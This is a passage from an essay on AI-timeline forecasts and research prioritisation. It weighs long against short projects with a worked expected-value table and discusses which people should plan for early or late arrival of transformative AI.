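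Several commenters doubted this. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to tell the AI to pursue the agenda, so a theory that company leaders don't respect may never be developed further. John Wentworth replied that outsiders could continue the work themselves using publicly sold models. That answer depends on companies continuing to sell their best models and on outsiders having enough computing power. Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of such research by about a factor of 10, since the same people could be working on existing systems. He also suspected that researchers attached to slow agendas might welcome any argument that justified continuing them.

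Vaintrob's group and Nesov both expect AI to do much of the later research, yet they draw nearly opposite lessons. The value of research done now depends on whether AI could later redo it quickly from scratch. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for years. An AI in 2035 could analyse the records in an afternoon, but it couldn't go back and collect blood samples that nobody had taken over the previous ten years. The case for leaving it a half-written proof is much weaker, because a sufficiently good AI mathematician might not need one.

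### One eight-year project or eight one-year projects

Suppose someone has eight years to work, starting now, and can do either eight one-year projects in a row, each worth 1 unit, or one eight-year project. A project is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. On the later timeline, close to Ord's, transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each of the eight years and a 60% chance of arriving afterwards. On the earlier timeline, close to Kokotajlo's as given in Ord's essay, it has a 15% chance of arriving in the first year, a 55% chance spread evenly over the next seven, and a 30% chance of arriving afterwards.

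The table shows how many units the eight-year project must be worth to match the short ones.

| Assumption | Later timeline | Earlier timeline |
|---|---|---|
| AI never interrupts the work | 8 | 8 |
| AI may arrive before a project is finished | 10 | 15 |
| Finished short projects also count triple if AI arrives within the eight years | 15 | 30 |

On the later timeline, for example, the eight short projects have an expected value of 6.2 units. The long project has a 60% chance of succeeding, so to match them it must be worth 6.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 10 units, if it succeeds. If early arrival triples the leverage of finished work, the short projects are worth 9 units and the long one must be worth 15.

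On the later timeline, the risk of interruption raises the bar by only about 30%, and tripling the leverage raises it by another 45%. On the earlier timeline, each change roughly doubles it. A project like Giving What We Can, if it works, could clear even a bar of 30, but an ordinary eight-year project probably wouldn't. The person also has to account for the chance that the long project fails for reasons unrelated to AI.

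### Who could work on which dates

People who share the same timeline can sensibly plan for different dates because they have different opportunities. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts can change something within months, so Delaney wants them to concentrate on very early arrival. A 17-year-old student has little influence on what happens in 2028, but will be 27 when the ten-to-twenty-year window opens in December 2036 and 37 when it closes. American federal policy matters for almost any arrival date, while policy in China and in middle-sized powers matters more for later dates.

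MacAskill and Taylor add that running for state office is mostly useful if transformative AI arrives later, since the post may lead to a more powerful one. The same goes for building up AI safety research in China, which would take years and would matter most if China took the lead. Someone who can write a detailed plan using existing safety techniques should write it for an early date, when there would be no time to invent better ones.

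Nobody seems to know how the field divides its effort, and Delaney suggests finding out. Ord thinks that specialists already lean heavily towards early arrival, perhaps too heavily, while governments and the rest of society do too little about it. Levin doubts that the field's division is far from his adjusted shares. Another commenter on Ord's essay disagrees with him, saying that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Each of them could be right about the part of the field they know.

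Ord and Greenblatt both give a wide range of dates for when transformative AI might arrive, and their timelines differ less than their advice suggests. They disagree more about how much extra an hour of work is worth if AI arrives early. The only estimate anyone has offered of that extra value comes from a survey about something else.

They may also want different things from the work. The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that much of the effort should go to improving futures without AI takeover, and that this work has more leverage at later dates. He currently accepts neither claim but is very unsure. Someone who accepted both would have good reason to plan for the 2040s even if they shared Greenblatt's forecast.

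The remaining disagreement is about whether early work carries over, which probably depends on the kind of work. Security standards for data centres could protect AI in 2028 and still be useful in 2045. Friendships with the people who run today's leading company may be very useful in 2028, but of little use in 2045 if that company has gone bankrupt.
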